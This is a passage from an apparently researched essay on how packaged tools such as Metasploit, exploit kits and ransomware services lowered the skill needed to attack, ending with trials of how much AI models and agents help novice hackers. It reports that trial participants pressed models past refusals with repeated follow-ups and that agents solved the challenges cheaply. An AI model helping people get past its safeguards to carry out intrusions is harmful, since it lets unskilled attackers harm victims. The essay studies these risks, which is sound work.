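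Critics complained from early on that Metasploit let people carry out attacks that used to require more skill. Its defenders replied that an organisation can't tell whether an attack will work against it without trying one. Companies did use Metasploit this way. *The Three Levels of Exploit Testing* (Ford and Carvalho, 2014) says that it was often suggested for testing intrusion detection products, but expresses reservations about how well it suited the job. The paper also notes that other developers had built many front ends to make Metasploit easier to use, which would have helped beginners among both attackers and defenders.

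Both sides could be right, because a hospital's tester and a teenage intruder can use the same exploit. The tester then has to persuade somebody to fix the flaw on every affected machine, while the intruder only has to find one machine that hasn't been fixed. Free exploits therefore help well-run organisations protect themselves and leave badly run ones more exposed. The same may prove true of ARTEX and the other free AI attack frameworks of 2026.

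Metasploit packaged exploits for hundreds of flaws, each with its own history, so it has no single date of first skilled use. But the wait for a packaged exploit became shorter after 1996, when it was four months for phf. In 2008, Linux Magazine's *How hacking got easy* put the wait for an easy-to-use version at "a few days or weeks". By 2013, according to Rich, Metasploit's contributors sometimes had one ready within hours of a flaw becoming public.

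Anyone could watch this happen, because the exploits were public and Rapid7 counted them in its announcements. The number of unskilled users was much harder to see, and nobody seems to have measured it, so there is no firm date for when novices took up Metasploit in large numbers.

### HD Moore's Law

In 2011 the security specialist Joshua Corman proposed HD Moore's Law: "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit." The name is a play on Moore's law, which describes the growth in the number of transistors on a computer chip.

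Corman argued that casual attackers are limited less by what they know than by what free tools can do. Withstanding Metasploit is therefore a useful minimum standard for defenders, since any beginner can download it.

The law works less well as a measurement. Rapid7's figures imply that the number of exploits in Metasploit grew by about 40% in the 16 months before December 2012, but casual attackers probably didn't become 40% more successful. An attacker needs only one exploit that works against the target. A new exploit for a popular program that people rarely update could matter more than 50 exploits for obscure ones.

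A narrower version of the law is easier to test. If casual attackers depend on public tools, attacks on a flaw should increase when a working exploit for it becomes public.

### Attacks before and after publication

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied flaws that attackers had used before anybody disclosed them, using data from 11 million computers running Symantec antivirus software. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched old download records for the earliest appearance of each file. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. For 15 of the 18, those early attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

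This comes close to measuring the lag itself. A few attackers, presumably skilled ones, had the exploit to themselves for about ten months before many more got it. The true period may be longer because the records began only in 2008.

The size of the jump is less reliable, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections after it. They also measured the effect of disclosure rather than of published exploit code. Public databases listed a release date for exploit code for only four of the 18 flaws, always within a day of disclosure, so the two effects can't be separated.

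The research firm Cyentia Institute studied exploit code directly, using data from Kenna Security, which helps customers decide which flaws to fix first. Their first report, *Prioritization to Prediction*, covered 94,597 flaws published through 2017. Attackers had exploited about 5% of the flaws with public exploit code and 0.8% of those without it, a sevenfold difference. Detected attacks on a flaw increased fivefold when somebody released exploit code for it.

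Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) repeated the analysis with almost 60,000 newer flaws and records from nearly 500 organisations. About a third of the flaws that attackers exploited had public exploit code. Together, these flaws accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the other exploited flaws, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations.

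Attacks also happened an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the fix than when the fix came first. An earlier volume, Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), compared the pace of attack and repair for 473 exploited flaws over 15 months. Attackers were ahead for about nine of those months, and for 12 when exploit code preceded the fix.

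In the 2021 volume, Cyentia's researchers checked whether public code might only make attacks easier to detect, since security companies can use it to write the signatures that their products look for. If attacks had been going on unnoticed, a new signature should have revealed many of them on its first day, but under 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on that day. Early publication also didn't push defenders to act sooner, as they took about ten days longer, on average, to fix flaws whose exploit code had come out first.

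The researchers go too far in saying that they ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift. People who write exploits prefer flaws that are easy to use and affect popular software, and attackers would prefer those flaws even without public code. Some code may also become public because attackers are already using it. The 15-fold difference therefore probably overstates the effect of publication. The fivefold rise is stronger evidence because it compares the same flaws before and after release, although better detection may explain part of it.

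Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, which should make its flaws easier to exploit. LinuxInsider reported in 2010 that Sam Ransbotham of Boston College had analysed 400 million security alerts from 960 companies. He found that attacks on open-source flaws were more numerous, reached more targets and began about three days sooner than attacks on flaws in closed software.

Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity sold a commercial rival to Metasploit, objected in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010) that a single widely exploited flaw in the blogging software WordPress could change the result. Microsoft also bundles its fixes, so attackers who study a bundle have reason to build an exploit for only one of the flaws in it, whereas open-source projects release fixes one at a time. These are good objections, and three days is a small difference in any case.

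Moore also had doubts about this kind of evidence. Dark Reading's *What The IPS Saw* describes a study in which HP compared alerts from about 1,000 customers before and after software makers released fixes. Moore found the data interesting but did not think HP had made a compelling case that attacks increase after a fix comes out.

Together, the studies support the narrow version of Corman's law, at least in direction. Attacks become more common once exploit code is public, probably several times more common for a typical exploited flaw. None of the studies shows what share of the additional attackers were novices.

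### MPack, Blackhole and Angler

An exploit kit ran on a web server and attacked the computers that visited it, so its user didn't have to look for vulnerable computers as Metasploit's users did. The kit identified each visitor's browser and plug-ins and chose an exploit to match. If the exploit worked, the visitor's computer installed whatever malicious program the kit's user had selected. Security researchers call this a drive-by download.

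*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) traces exploit kits back to at least MPack in 2006. Skilled attackers were using drive-by downloads earlier, since a study published in February 2006 had already found them in a search of 18 million web addresses. Over the next six years, sellers took over more and more of the work.

| Product | What the seller supplied | What the customer supplied | Price |
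|---|---|---|---|
| Kit licence, such as Phoenix | Exploits and the software to run them | Server, visitors, malware | $400 in 2009, from $2,200 by 2012 |
| Rented server, such as Blackhole | Exploits, updates, server, web addresses, support | Visitors, malware | $50 for an hour to $500 for a month |
| Paid installation | Everything up to the infected computer | Malware | Fee per installation |

Blackhole's customers no longer had to understand browser flaws, keep exploits up to date or run a server. They still needed malware to install, visitors to infect and a way to make money from the infected machines, but they could buy most of that too. One service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visitors and sent those visitors to Blackhole. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9% to 14% of visitors. At that rate, $3 of traffic would infect at least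 90 computers, at about three cents each, though cheap traffic may have had a lower infection rate. Even a month's rental cost well under $1,000, the budget at the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers.

Grier and colleagues measured how common the kits were by analysing about 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had collected in the spring of 2012, along with more than 10,000 programs that the sites tried to install. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the addresses. About 47% of the websites that sent visitors to an attack led to a kit that the researchers could recognise. Their summary reports a share of 92% for nine kits, but the 47% figure is safer because the higher one seems to include direct links to malicious files, where the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved.

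The kits delivered 32 families of malware. Blackhole delivered the widest range, so it probably had many different customers. But a common kit didn't necessarily have many customers. Incognito was the second most common, yet 92% of the web addresses leading to it delivered the same password-stealing program, which could have been the work of a small group. Grier and colleagues did not identify the customers or assess their skill.

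Packaging had therefore begun by 2006, and mass use by 2012. The lag between them was at most six years and may have been much shorter, because the 2012 study found the kits already dominant. Earlier signs included a 2010 overview of the kits by the antivirus company McAfee and reports of their prices by other security firms. The price of a Phoenix licence rose more than fivefold in about two years, which suggests growing demand, although the product may also have improved. Google could measure the kits' share of malicious sites directly, but only by collecting the addresses and identifying the kit behind each one.

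Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reports that Blackhole's developer used the profits from renting out the kit to buy custom exploits, then put them in a second, more expensive kit for a much smaller group. Ordinary customers got the cheaper kit, so part of the lag before new exploits reached them was a business decision.

The kits were not especially sophisticated technically. Vadim Kotov and Fabio Massacci studied their code and found that a typical kit contained only a handful of exploits. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites this result and adds that keeping an old exploit useful took little effort, because sellers could automatically disguise the malicious code from antivirus programs within minutes.

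Blackhole declined after Russian police arrested its author in October 2013. Grier and colleagues had warned a year earlier that many others could replace any kit that disappeared, and they were right. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) shows as many as 28 kits active in a single year. A newer kit, Angler, led the market by 2015. It exploited flaws in the browser plug-ins Silverlight and Flash, and Flash was on more than a billion devices.

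Angler vanished in June 2016, shortly after Russian police arrested members of a gang that specialised in bank account theft. This time no successor reached the same size. Police had removed a market leader both times, so arrests alone don't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that fewer visitors were vulnerable. Browsers had begun to update themselves and to block Flash by default, and Adobe withdrew Flash at the end of 2020. The 2021 Cyentia volume shows how much automatic updates can matter. Organisations took about 22 days to reach a given stage of repair for Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP software.

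For anyone who depended on a kit, this was a more serious setback than an arrest. A skilled attacker could look for flaws in other software, but a renter who had never written an exploit couldn't replace the kit and had to wait for someone to sell a new product. Some criminals moved to other services, including those that supply ransomware to "affiliates".

### Why most attackers reuse old exploits

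A kit's sellers could stay in business with a handful of exploits because most customers needed no more. Allodi (2015) examined 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws between 2009 and 2012. In almost every category of software, fewer than 10% of the exploited flaws accounted for more than 90% of the attacks.

Allodi and colleagues explain this with their model of the "work-averse attacker". The model covers attackers who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, not those who pursue one valuable target. Building a new exploit takes a lot of work, while continuing to use an old one takes almost none. The old exploit earns less over time as people fix their machines, but the decline can be slow. Suppose a million computers have a flaw, and every six months owners fix 90% of those still vulnerable. After six months, 100,000 are still vulnerable, and after a year, 10,000 are.

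The attacker has to decide how long to wait before paying for a new exploit. The model gives the best time as

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × ΔN]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the income from each infected computer, and ΔN is the number of additional computers that the new exploit would reach. The rate at which owners fix their machines is λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait gets longer if the exploit is expensive. It gets shorter if each infection pays well or if the exploit opens up many new targets. A second exploit for the same version of the same program usually opens up no new targets at all, so the attacker has little reason to build one.

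To test this, Allodi and colleagues used up to three years of Symantec records from more than a million computers. They paired each attack with a later one on a similar computer and checked whether the flaw was the same. Repeat attacks on the same flaw were by far the most common. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a different flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of the pairs 1,000 days apart still involved the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated that an exploit lasted two years before attackers replaced it.

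One apparent exception turned out to support the model. Attackers had used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, which, under the model, they had no reason to do. But the second exploit was mostly a rearranged copy of the first, so it had taken almost no work to make.

This slowness can be consistent with Bilge and Dumitras's finding that 42% of the flaws that attackers eventually exploited came under attack within 30 days of disclosure. The first attack and most later attacks can come from different people. Somebody usually moves quickly, while most attackers keep using the exploits they already have. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own exploits and mostly take them from a shared pool. Somebody who rents a kit or downloads Metasploit gets exploits already packaged, so their C is close to zero, and the packager's C determines how long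 they wait.

In the simpler of the two statistical methods Allodi and colleagues used, the model accounted for at most 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. The records also don't identify individual attackers, so nobody could observe an attacker deciding to wait.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge two other explanations for the same pattern. Perhaps only a few people can write reliable exploits, and they are too busy to produce more. Or perhaps the criminal supply chain is inefficient, so attackers have trouble finding the parts they need. The researchers think the first explanation is unlikely because underground markets have many competing sellers.

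AI could help settle the question, because it lowers C for everybody, as Ament and colleagues' Firefox exploits showed. If a shortage of exploit writers was holding attackers back, a lower C should quickly increase the number of different flaws that mass attackers use. If most attackers were content with the exploits they had, they will change little until those exploits stop working.

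## Ransomware as a service

Someone who rented an exploit kit could infect computers but still had to find a way to make money from them. Ransomware provides a way by encrypting the victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. Since 2015, developers have supplied it as a service to people who carry out the attacks and share the ransom with them. Researchers know an unusual amount about this business because leakers and police have exposed the internal records of two of the largest services, Conti and LockBit. The LockBit records show how many people signed up and how many succeeded, which nobody ever counted for Metasploit or the exploit kits.

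### Developers, affiliates and access brokers

*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators and affiliates divide the work. Operators write the ransomware, run the website where victims pay, and publish stolen data if a victim refuses. Affiliates choose the victims, break in, run the ransomware and usually negotiate. Instead of breaking in themselves, they can buy access to a company's network from an access broker who has already broken in.

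The operators take a share of each ransom. Bitcoin transactions are public, so Gray, Cable and colleagues could look for ransoms that were immediately split by an exact percentage. They found 17 such cases among 32 addresses that had received ransoms for Conti. Conti kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%. Its predecessor, Ryuk, most often kept 35%. LockBit advertised a 20% commission, which *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) confirmed by tracing 16 payments.

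Affiliates of most services had to trust the operators to pass on their share of the ransom. LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom themselves but withheld the decryption tool until it received its commission, according to Gray, Manatova and colleagues in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*.

Conti was run more like an ordinary company. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked more than 168,000 of its chat messages in response to Russia's invasion. One manager's monthly budget was $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. Conti found some programmers through ordinary job sites, and some did not know what their employer did.

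### From Tox to LockBit

The first developers of modern ransomware had to do everything themselves. *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023) examines several of these early families and notes that a basic version was easy to write. Writing one without mistakes was harder, and early samples had flaws that let victims recover at least some of their files without paying. Developers usually fixed these flaws in the next version.

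Users of the Tox service didn't have to write any code: they registered on a website, chose a ransom amount and downloaded a finished program. Later services changed who could join.

| Service | Started | Who could join | Operators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox | May 2015 | Anyone who registered | 20% |
| Cerber | Early 2016 | Affiliates recruited on criminal forums | 40% |
| GandCrab | January 2018 | Affiliates recruited on criminal forums | 30–40% |
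| REvil | April 2019 | A small number of selected affiliates | 30–40% |
| Conti | 2020 | Salaried staff and skilled intruders | Usually 20% |
| LockBit | January 2020 | Selected affiliates, who paid thousands of dollars to join | 20% |
| LockBit's "lite" panel | December 2024 | Anyone with $777 | 20% |

In 2015, people who couldn't program could therefore take part, less than two years after CryptoLocker made this kind of extortion notorious. At first most victims were individuals, who paid a few hundred dollars each. Attackers then found that companies would pay far more if they lost their whole network, and from November 2019 the Maze group also threatened to publish stolen files. These attacks needed somebody who could find their way around a corporate network, so operators became choosier about who could join.

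LockBit's administrator told a forum in January 2020 that the group cared about quality rather than quantity. In late 2021 Conti advertised for "top networkers" who could get past security software. Finding a service also became harder for outsiders. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in May 2021, three large criminal forums banned ransomware advertisements. The forum that replaced them, RAMP, was at first open only to criminals with a reputation.

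Most of the money came in during this selective period. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) uses a crowd-sourced collection of payment addresses to compare ransomware services with "commodity" ransomware, which its owners run themselves. The services earned $95.7 million and the commodity groups $5.5 million. Five services took about three quarters of the $95.7 million. Early services, mainly Locky, brought in relatively little between 2015 and 2019, and the largest monthly totals, in May and June 2021, came from a few victims who paid very large ransoms. The collection includes only payments that were reported or traced, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

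LockBit returned to open recruitment only after police had nearly destroyed it. In February 2024, police seized its servers in an international campaign called Operation Cronos, and in May the investigators named its administrator. That December, LockBit launched a "lite" version of its control panel with automatic registration. Security Blue Team's *Understanding the LockBit Ransomware Breach* recounts an interview in which LockBit, asked how it vetted affiliates, answered that anyone could now use a panel. Searchlight Cyber found that LockBit also sent its recruitment pitch to victims.

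The median user registered about 36 minutes after receiving an invitation, and those who built ransomware typically did so within about seven hours. Castaño and colleagues think LockBit used the panel to scout for talent, while Gray, Manatova and colleagues think it was trying to make up for lost income, though it may have been doing both.

### How many affiliates succeeded

Trend Micro attributes 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023, before the takedown, to LockBit. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* gives figures from the servers that investigators seized. In May 2025 an unknown hacker leaked the database of LockBit's lite panel, so researchers can compare the selective programme with the open one.

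| | LockBit until February 2024 | Lite panel, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 194 | 75 |
| Built ransomware for an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | About 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

Even in the selective programme, more than half of the affiliates apparently never earned anything. Some may have joined too late. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* describes the registered affiliates as groups and individuals, so not every account belonged to one person.

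The drop from 41% to 13% may not be due to the newcomers' lack of skill, because the lite panel's records cover only about four months and Operation Cronos had given victims good reason to doubt that LockBit would keep its promises. Many victims who paid had trouble decrypting their files. Gray, Manatova and colleagues also report that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54% to 11.5%. This comparison is wrong, because the 54% comes from dividing the 80 affiliates who received money by the 148 who built attacks, so it doesn't measure the share of victims who paid.

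LockBit's labels allow a fairer comparison because they distinguish between people who used the same panel in the same months. Castaño and colleagues count 62 accounts that LockBit had tagged "newbie" and five it had tagged "verified". Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* names the five verified affiliates and lists ten affiliates whose victims paid. Those ten include all five verified affiliates, so at most five of the 62 newbies (8%) can have received a ransom.

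The difference in income was even larger. By Trellix's figures, the five successful affiliates without the "verified" tag collected a total of about $73,000, roughly 3% of an estimated $2.3 million. Most of the $2.3 million came from a single $2 million ransom paid to a verified affiliate. Without that ransom, the five affiliates' share would have been about 22%.

The labels are an imperfect measure of skill. LockBit may have verified people because they had already brought in money, in which case the tag would partly reflect past success rather than predict it. A "newbie" could also be new to LockBit but not to crime. One affiliate without the verified tag had worked with the rival service RansomHub and moved to LockBit in the middle of a negotiation, which then continued with the same victim. Castaño and colleagues think at least seven users had belonged to LockBit before the takedown.

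Affiliates who earn nothing can still do damage, because a victim that refuses to pay, such as a hospital, still has to rebuild its systems. Only 13 of the lite panel's 75 accounts lacked the newbie tag, so at least 22 of the 35 that negotiated with victims had it. Most of these people had presumably encrypted somebody's files. In the earlier programme, 39 affiliates had attacked and negotiated without receiving a ransom.

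The claim that ransomware services "let novices in" is therefore true of membership and probably of some attacks, but much less true of income. Counting sign-ups overstates the number of capable attackers, and counting ransom payments leaves out much of the harm caused by extortionists who never get paid. Victims were spread more evenly than income. On the lite panel, the three most active affiliates accounted for 37 of the 103 victims (36%), while a single payment made up 86% of the income.

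Weak affiliates can also be hard for outsiders to detect. Arete, a ransomware response firm, never encountered the version of LockBit used on the lite panel during 2025. Yet the leaked database contains negotiations with about a hundred victims. China was the most common target, and many victims were small companies, so the victims may never have called a large Western response firm.

### When the Babuk and LockBit builders leaked

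Affiliate programmes vet their members, or at least charge them. Once a builder (a tool that turns a few settings into working ransomware) leaks, anyone can use it for free. Several leaks in 2021 and 2022 were therefore natural experiments in what happens when both the fee and the vetting disappear.

| What leaked | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Babuk's builder | June 2021 | A new attacker was using it within about a week |
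| Babuk's full source code | September 2021 | Few signs of reuse until early 2022, then ten related families by mid-2023 |
| Chaos builder, version 5 | April 2022 | A rebranded version in May 2022, and a surge of new strains in 2023 |
| LockBit 3.0's builder | September 2022 | An unknown group used it almost immediately |

How soon a leaked tool was first reused depended on how finished it was. Vumetric's *Leaked Babuk Locker ransomware builder used in new attacks* (2021) describes a "very active" campaign against victims worldwide soon after Babuk's builder appeared online. The source code took longer to spread because its users had to adapt and compile it.

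Many of those who used Babuk's leaked source code were already skilled. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* traces ten families to Babuk's program for attacking ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. These families include versions from the established groups Play and Conti. Conti's leaked chats show that its programmers were struggling to get their own ESXi program to work in early 2021. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak. SentinelLABS also found similarities to a REvil program, but that link is tentative, and the groups may have hired the same developer.

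Newer groups also benefited. Cisco Talos, a security research team, reported that one of them, RA Group, began operating in April 2023, 19 months after the leak, and soon compromised four companies in the United States and South Korea. But researchers mostly watch for Windows malware, so they may have missed earlier attacks on other systems.

The first user of the leaked LockBit builder was similar. Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* describes how Kaspersky's investigators found an intrusion by a group calling itself the National Hazard Agency. Its members were probably not beginners. The group's methods resembled those of the leading ransomware gangs, and it demanded $3 million, according to Dark Reading's *Cybercriminals Harness Leaked LockBit Builder in Wave of New Attacks*.

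Kaspersky later examined 396 samples of LockBit 3.0, most of which came from the leaked builders. In 77 of them, or 19%, the ransom note didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders had made them. One group can produce many samples, though, so 19% is not the share of attackers who were outsiders. Outsiders may also have kept LockBit's name to frighten victims or avoid blame. LockBit claimed that impostors had used its name in a January 2024 attack on a Russian security company.

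Many samples used the builder's default settings. Kaspersky attributes this to haste or laziness, but inexperience would produce the same pattern. Rapid7 (2025) says the leak made it easy for the least skilled attackers to join in, but gives no count of them. It also found the program still circulating in 2025 under Babuk's name.

The best evidence of beginners comes from the cruder Chaos builder and its rebranded version, Yashma. Cisco Talos found that users of leaked ransomware, mostly from this family, demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while the best-known gangs typically asked for millions. Talos suggests these users were cautious individuals or newcomers. Low demands may also reflect poorer victims, so they are only an indirect sign of low skill. The surge in new strains began in early 2023, at least eight months after the leak.

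Some sellers aimed at the same customers with cheap, crude ransomware, which Sophos (2024) found on criminal forums at a median price of $375, compared with more than $1,000 for some affiliate kits. Buyers paid once and kept the whole ransom. Advertisements often appeared alongside requests for beginners' tutorials. SecurityBrief UK reports an estimate of only four attacks that used these products, though the real number is probably higher because individuals and small firms often don't report attacks.

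In all these cases, malware became freely available in a day, and competent attackers used it within days or months. Successful novices did not appear in large numbers as quickly, which suggests that malware was not the main thing they lacked.

### What affiliates still had to do themselves

Ransomware services took over almost all the programming. They also generated the encryption keys, hosted the page where victims made contact and supplied the decryption tool. Affiliates on the lite panel couldn't decrypt files themselves. Searchlight Cyber found that when a tool failed, many of them could only tell the victim to wait for the "boss".

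Negotiation became easier, but good judgement still helped. Castaño and colleagues grouped attackers' messages by meaning and found a recurring sequence of demands, test decryptions, threats and haggling, which suggests that affiliates followed a shared script. The panel generated the opening message, but affiliates still had to decide how much to ask for. They read stolen bank statements and insurance policies to work out what a victim could afford. One of the busiest affiliates usually asked for $25,000 to $120,000 and got paid by 57% of victims. Another asked for up to $2 million and got paid by only 17%, but earned more overall.

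Getting into a network remained the affiliate's job, unless a broker had already done it. Even then, the affiliate had to gain greater privileges, spread to other machines, find the valuable data and avoid detection. Conti tried to teach some of this with training manuals, which an unhappy affiliate leaked in August 2021. The manuals evidently weren't enough, because Conti kept advertising for experienced intruders.

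Gray, Manatova and colleagues see the same "talent pool bottleneck" in the lite panel. Almost three quarters of users built ransomware, which took little skill, but by the researchers' count only 13% of the 1,183 builds led to a compromised company. That figure overstates how hard it was to break in, because affiliates often made several builds for one victim and some builds were only tests. Counting users instead of builds avoids this problem. Of the 54 users who built ransomware, 35 reached a negotiation, so most apparently got into at least one network, perhaps a badly defended one.

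Castaño and colleagues conclude that new features reached LockBit's affiliates in weeks rather than months. They did not measure adoption directly, but their conclusion is plausible because a service can update every customer's tools at once. Even the least skilled affiliates could therefore get new features very soon after the developers built them, though these updates did not improve their skill at moving through a network.

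## Hacking trials with and without AI

LockBit's affiliates received finished ransomware, but they still needed the skill to move through a victim's network. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether AI can supply that kind of skill. Most of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises that a player solves by finding a text string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. A player either finds the string or doesn't, so researchers can easily compare people using AI, people working without it and AI agents working alone.

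### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned the trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours.

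Half of the participants could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half, the control group, worked without AI. The researchers also compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Few of the technical participants can have been experts, because almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The trial therefore compared beginners with moderately skilled people, so it can't show how much AI helps experts.

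The easiest chain produced the clearest difference.

| Estimated effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

In both rows, novices gained more from AI than technical participants did, much as the weaker agents gained most in the customer-support study. But the estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced differences of this size. If the 157 people were divided evenly into four groups (novices and technical participants, each with and without AI), each group would have about 39 members. The 13-point difference between the two gains would then have a standard error of roughly 12 to 16 points, so a gap that large could easily appear even if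 AI helped novices and technical participants equally.

The results also don't show that AI made no difference. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal in practice, but a trial would need about 96 novices in each arm to reliably detect a rise from 20% to 38%. The speed figures cover only people who completed a challenge. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

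AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, so it did more to get them started (onboarding) than to help them throughout (execution). Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. A hypothetical group of 100 novices attempting a chain of three questions shows how much the difference matters. Without AI, 40 answer the first question, half of those answer the second, and half of those who answer the second also answer the third.

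| | After question 1 | After question 2 | After question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Onboarding uplift only | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Execution uplift at every question | 60 | 45 | 34 |

In both cases, AI makes people one and a half times as likely to answer the first question. If the help stops there, the number who finish also rises by half, but if it continues, that number more than triples. Onboarding uplift would mostly increase the number of people who try an attack and persist with it. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

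*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes something similar in a single beginner. An undergraduate who had never tried hacking spent most of a year on CTFs with an agent framework, which helped mainly by providing an overview and a structure that made it easier to start. The student co-wrote the paper and had about six years' experience running computer systems, so the case is an anecdote about an unusually well-prepared novice.

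Safeguards slowed RAND's participants down. Half of those with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured uplift from models that sometimes refused requests, and an equally capable open-weight model without working safeguards might have helped more.

### Counting steps instead of finished attacks

When few people complete an attack, researchers can still measure how far they get. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight tasks that an unskilled opportunist might realistically attempt, covering five MITRE ATT&CK objectives. They divided each task into steps, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. 38 novices made 101 attempts, using either code generated by language models from mid-2025 or only the internet.

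The novices with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it. The 95% confidence interval is 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the effect is statistically significant but could be anywhere from trivial to substantial. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less conclusive. In that analysis, a person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming a person without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no effect. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few for this method. The group with the code did better on seven of the eight, but if the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 7% of the time.

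An average over eight tasks can't show whether the extra step was the one that had been stopping the novices or whether they just got stuck at the next one.

Among participants who did tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the best performers when they had the code. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided results, some of this apparent levelling is probably regression to the mean, because anyone who does unusually badly on one task tends to do better on the next, with or without help.

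### How many people a trial needs

Real attacks by novices usually fail, which makes improvement much harder to detect than in a trial where a fair share of beginners succeed. In the invented example used earlier to explain the shift, AI raised novices' success rate from 0.1% to 1%, enough for them to account for most of the added attacks. The standard formula for comparing two success rates shows how large a trial would have to be to detect this:

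n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that does. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.01, the formula gives

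n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.0099) / 0.000081 ≈ 1,055

A trial would therefore need about 1,050 people in each arm, or 2,100 altogether. At eight hours each, they would spend almost 17,000 hours hacking. Researchers should still expect only about one success without AI and 11 with it. The formula is an approximation that works poorly with so few successes, and an exact test would need somewhat more people.

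| Change in success rate, from the earlier example | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Experts, from 30% to 45% | About 160 |
| Novices, from 0.1% to 1% | About 1,050 |
| Novices, from 0.1% to 0.25% | About 12,000 |

The last row is the smallest gain that would let those novices add as many attacks as the experts. A trial could detect the experts' gain with 320 people in total but would need 24,000 people to detect an equally important gain among novices. Trials of realistic size are therefore biased towards showing that experts benefit first. If the AI arm had 39 novices with a true success rate of 1%, there would be a 68% chance that none of them succeeded, and the researchers would see no sign of a tenfold improvement.

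Researchers can run trials with far fewer people if they measure individual steps, as Che and colleagues did, or test the bottleneck tasks where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks, as Aguirre and colleagues suggest. But they then have to assume how the steps combine, and if no participant reaches the final step, they won't learn how hard that step is.

### The same challenges with an agent

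RAND's retest found a change large enough to be clear without a big sample. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved them all, each in under an hour and for less than $20 in total, from prompts that showed no real cyber knowledge. The remaining obstacle for a novice was installing Claude Code, which some non-technical people would still find daunting, though a chatbot can help with that too.

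One model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. That run may therefore have started with an advantage that the human participants lacked. If a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next intruder's agent may likewise find what the last one left.

The models in the retest were newer than in the trial, they could run commands themselves instead of only giving advice, and researchers rather than recruits operated them. The retest alone can't show how much each change contributed.

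A student hacking contest helps separate the first two. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 of the 95 contestants an AI assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. They also had autonomous agents attempt the same challenges using the same three models. All 17 challenges were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

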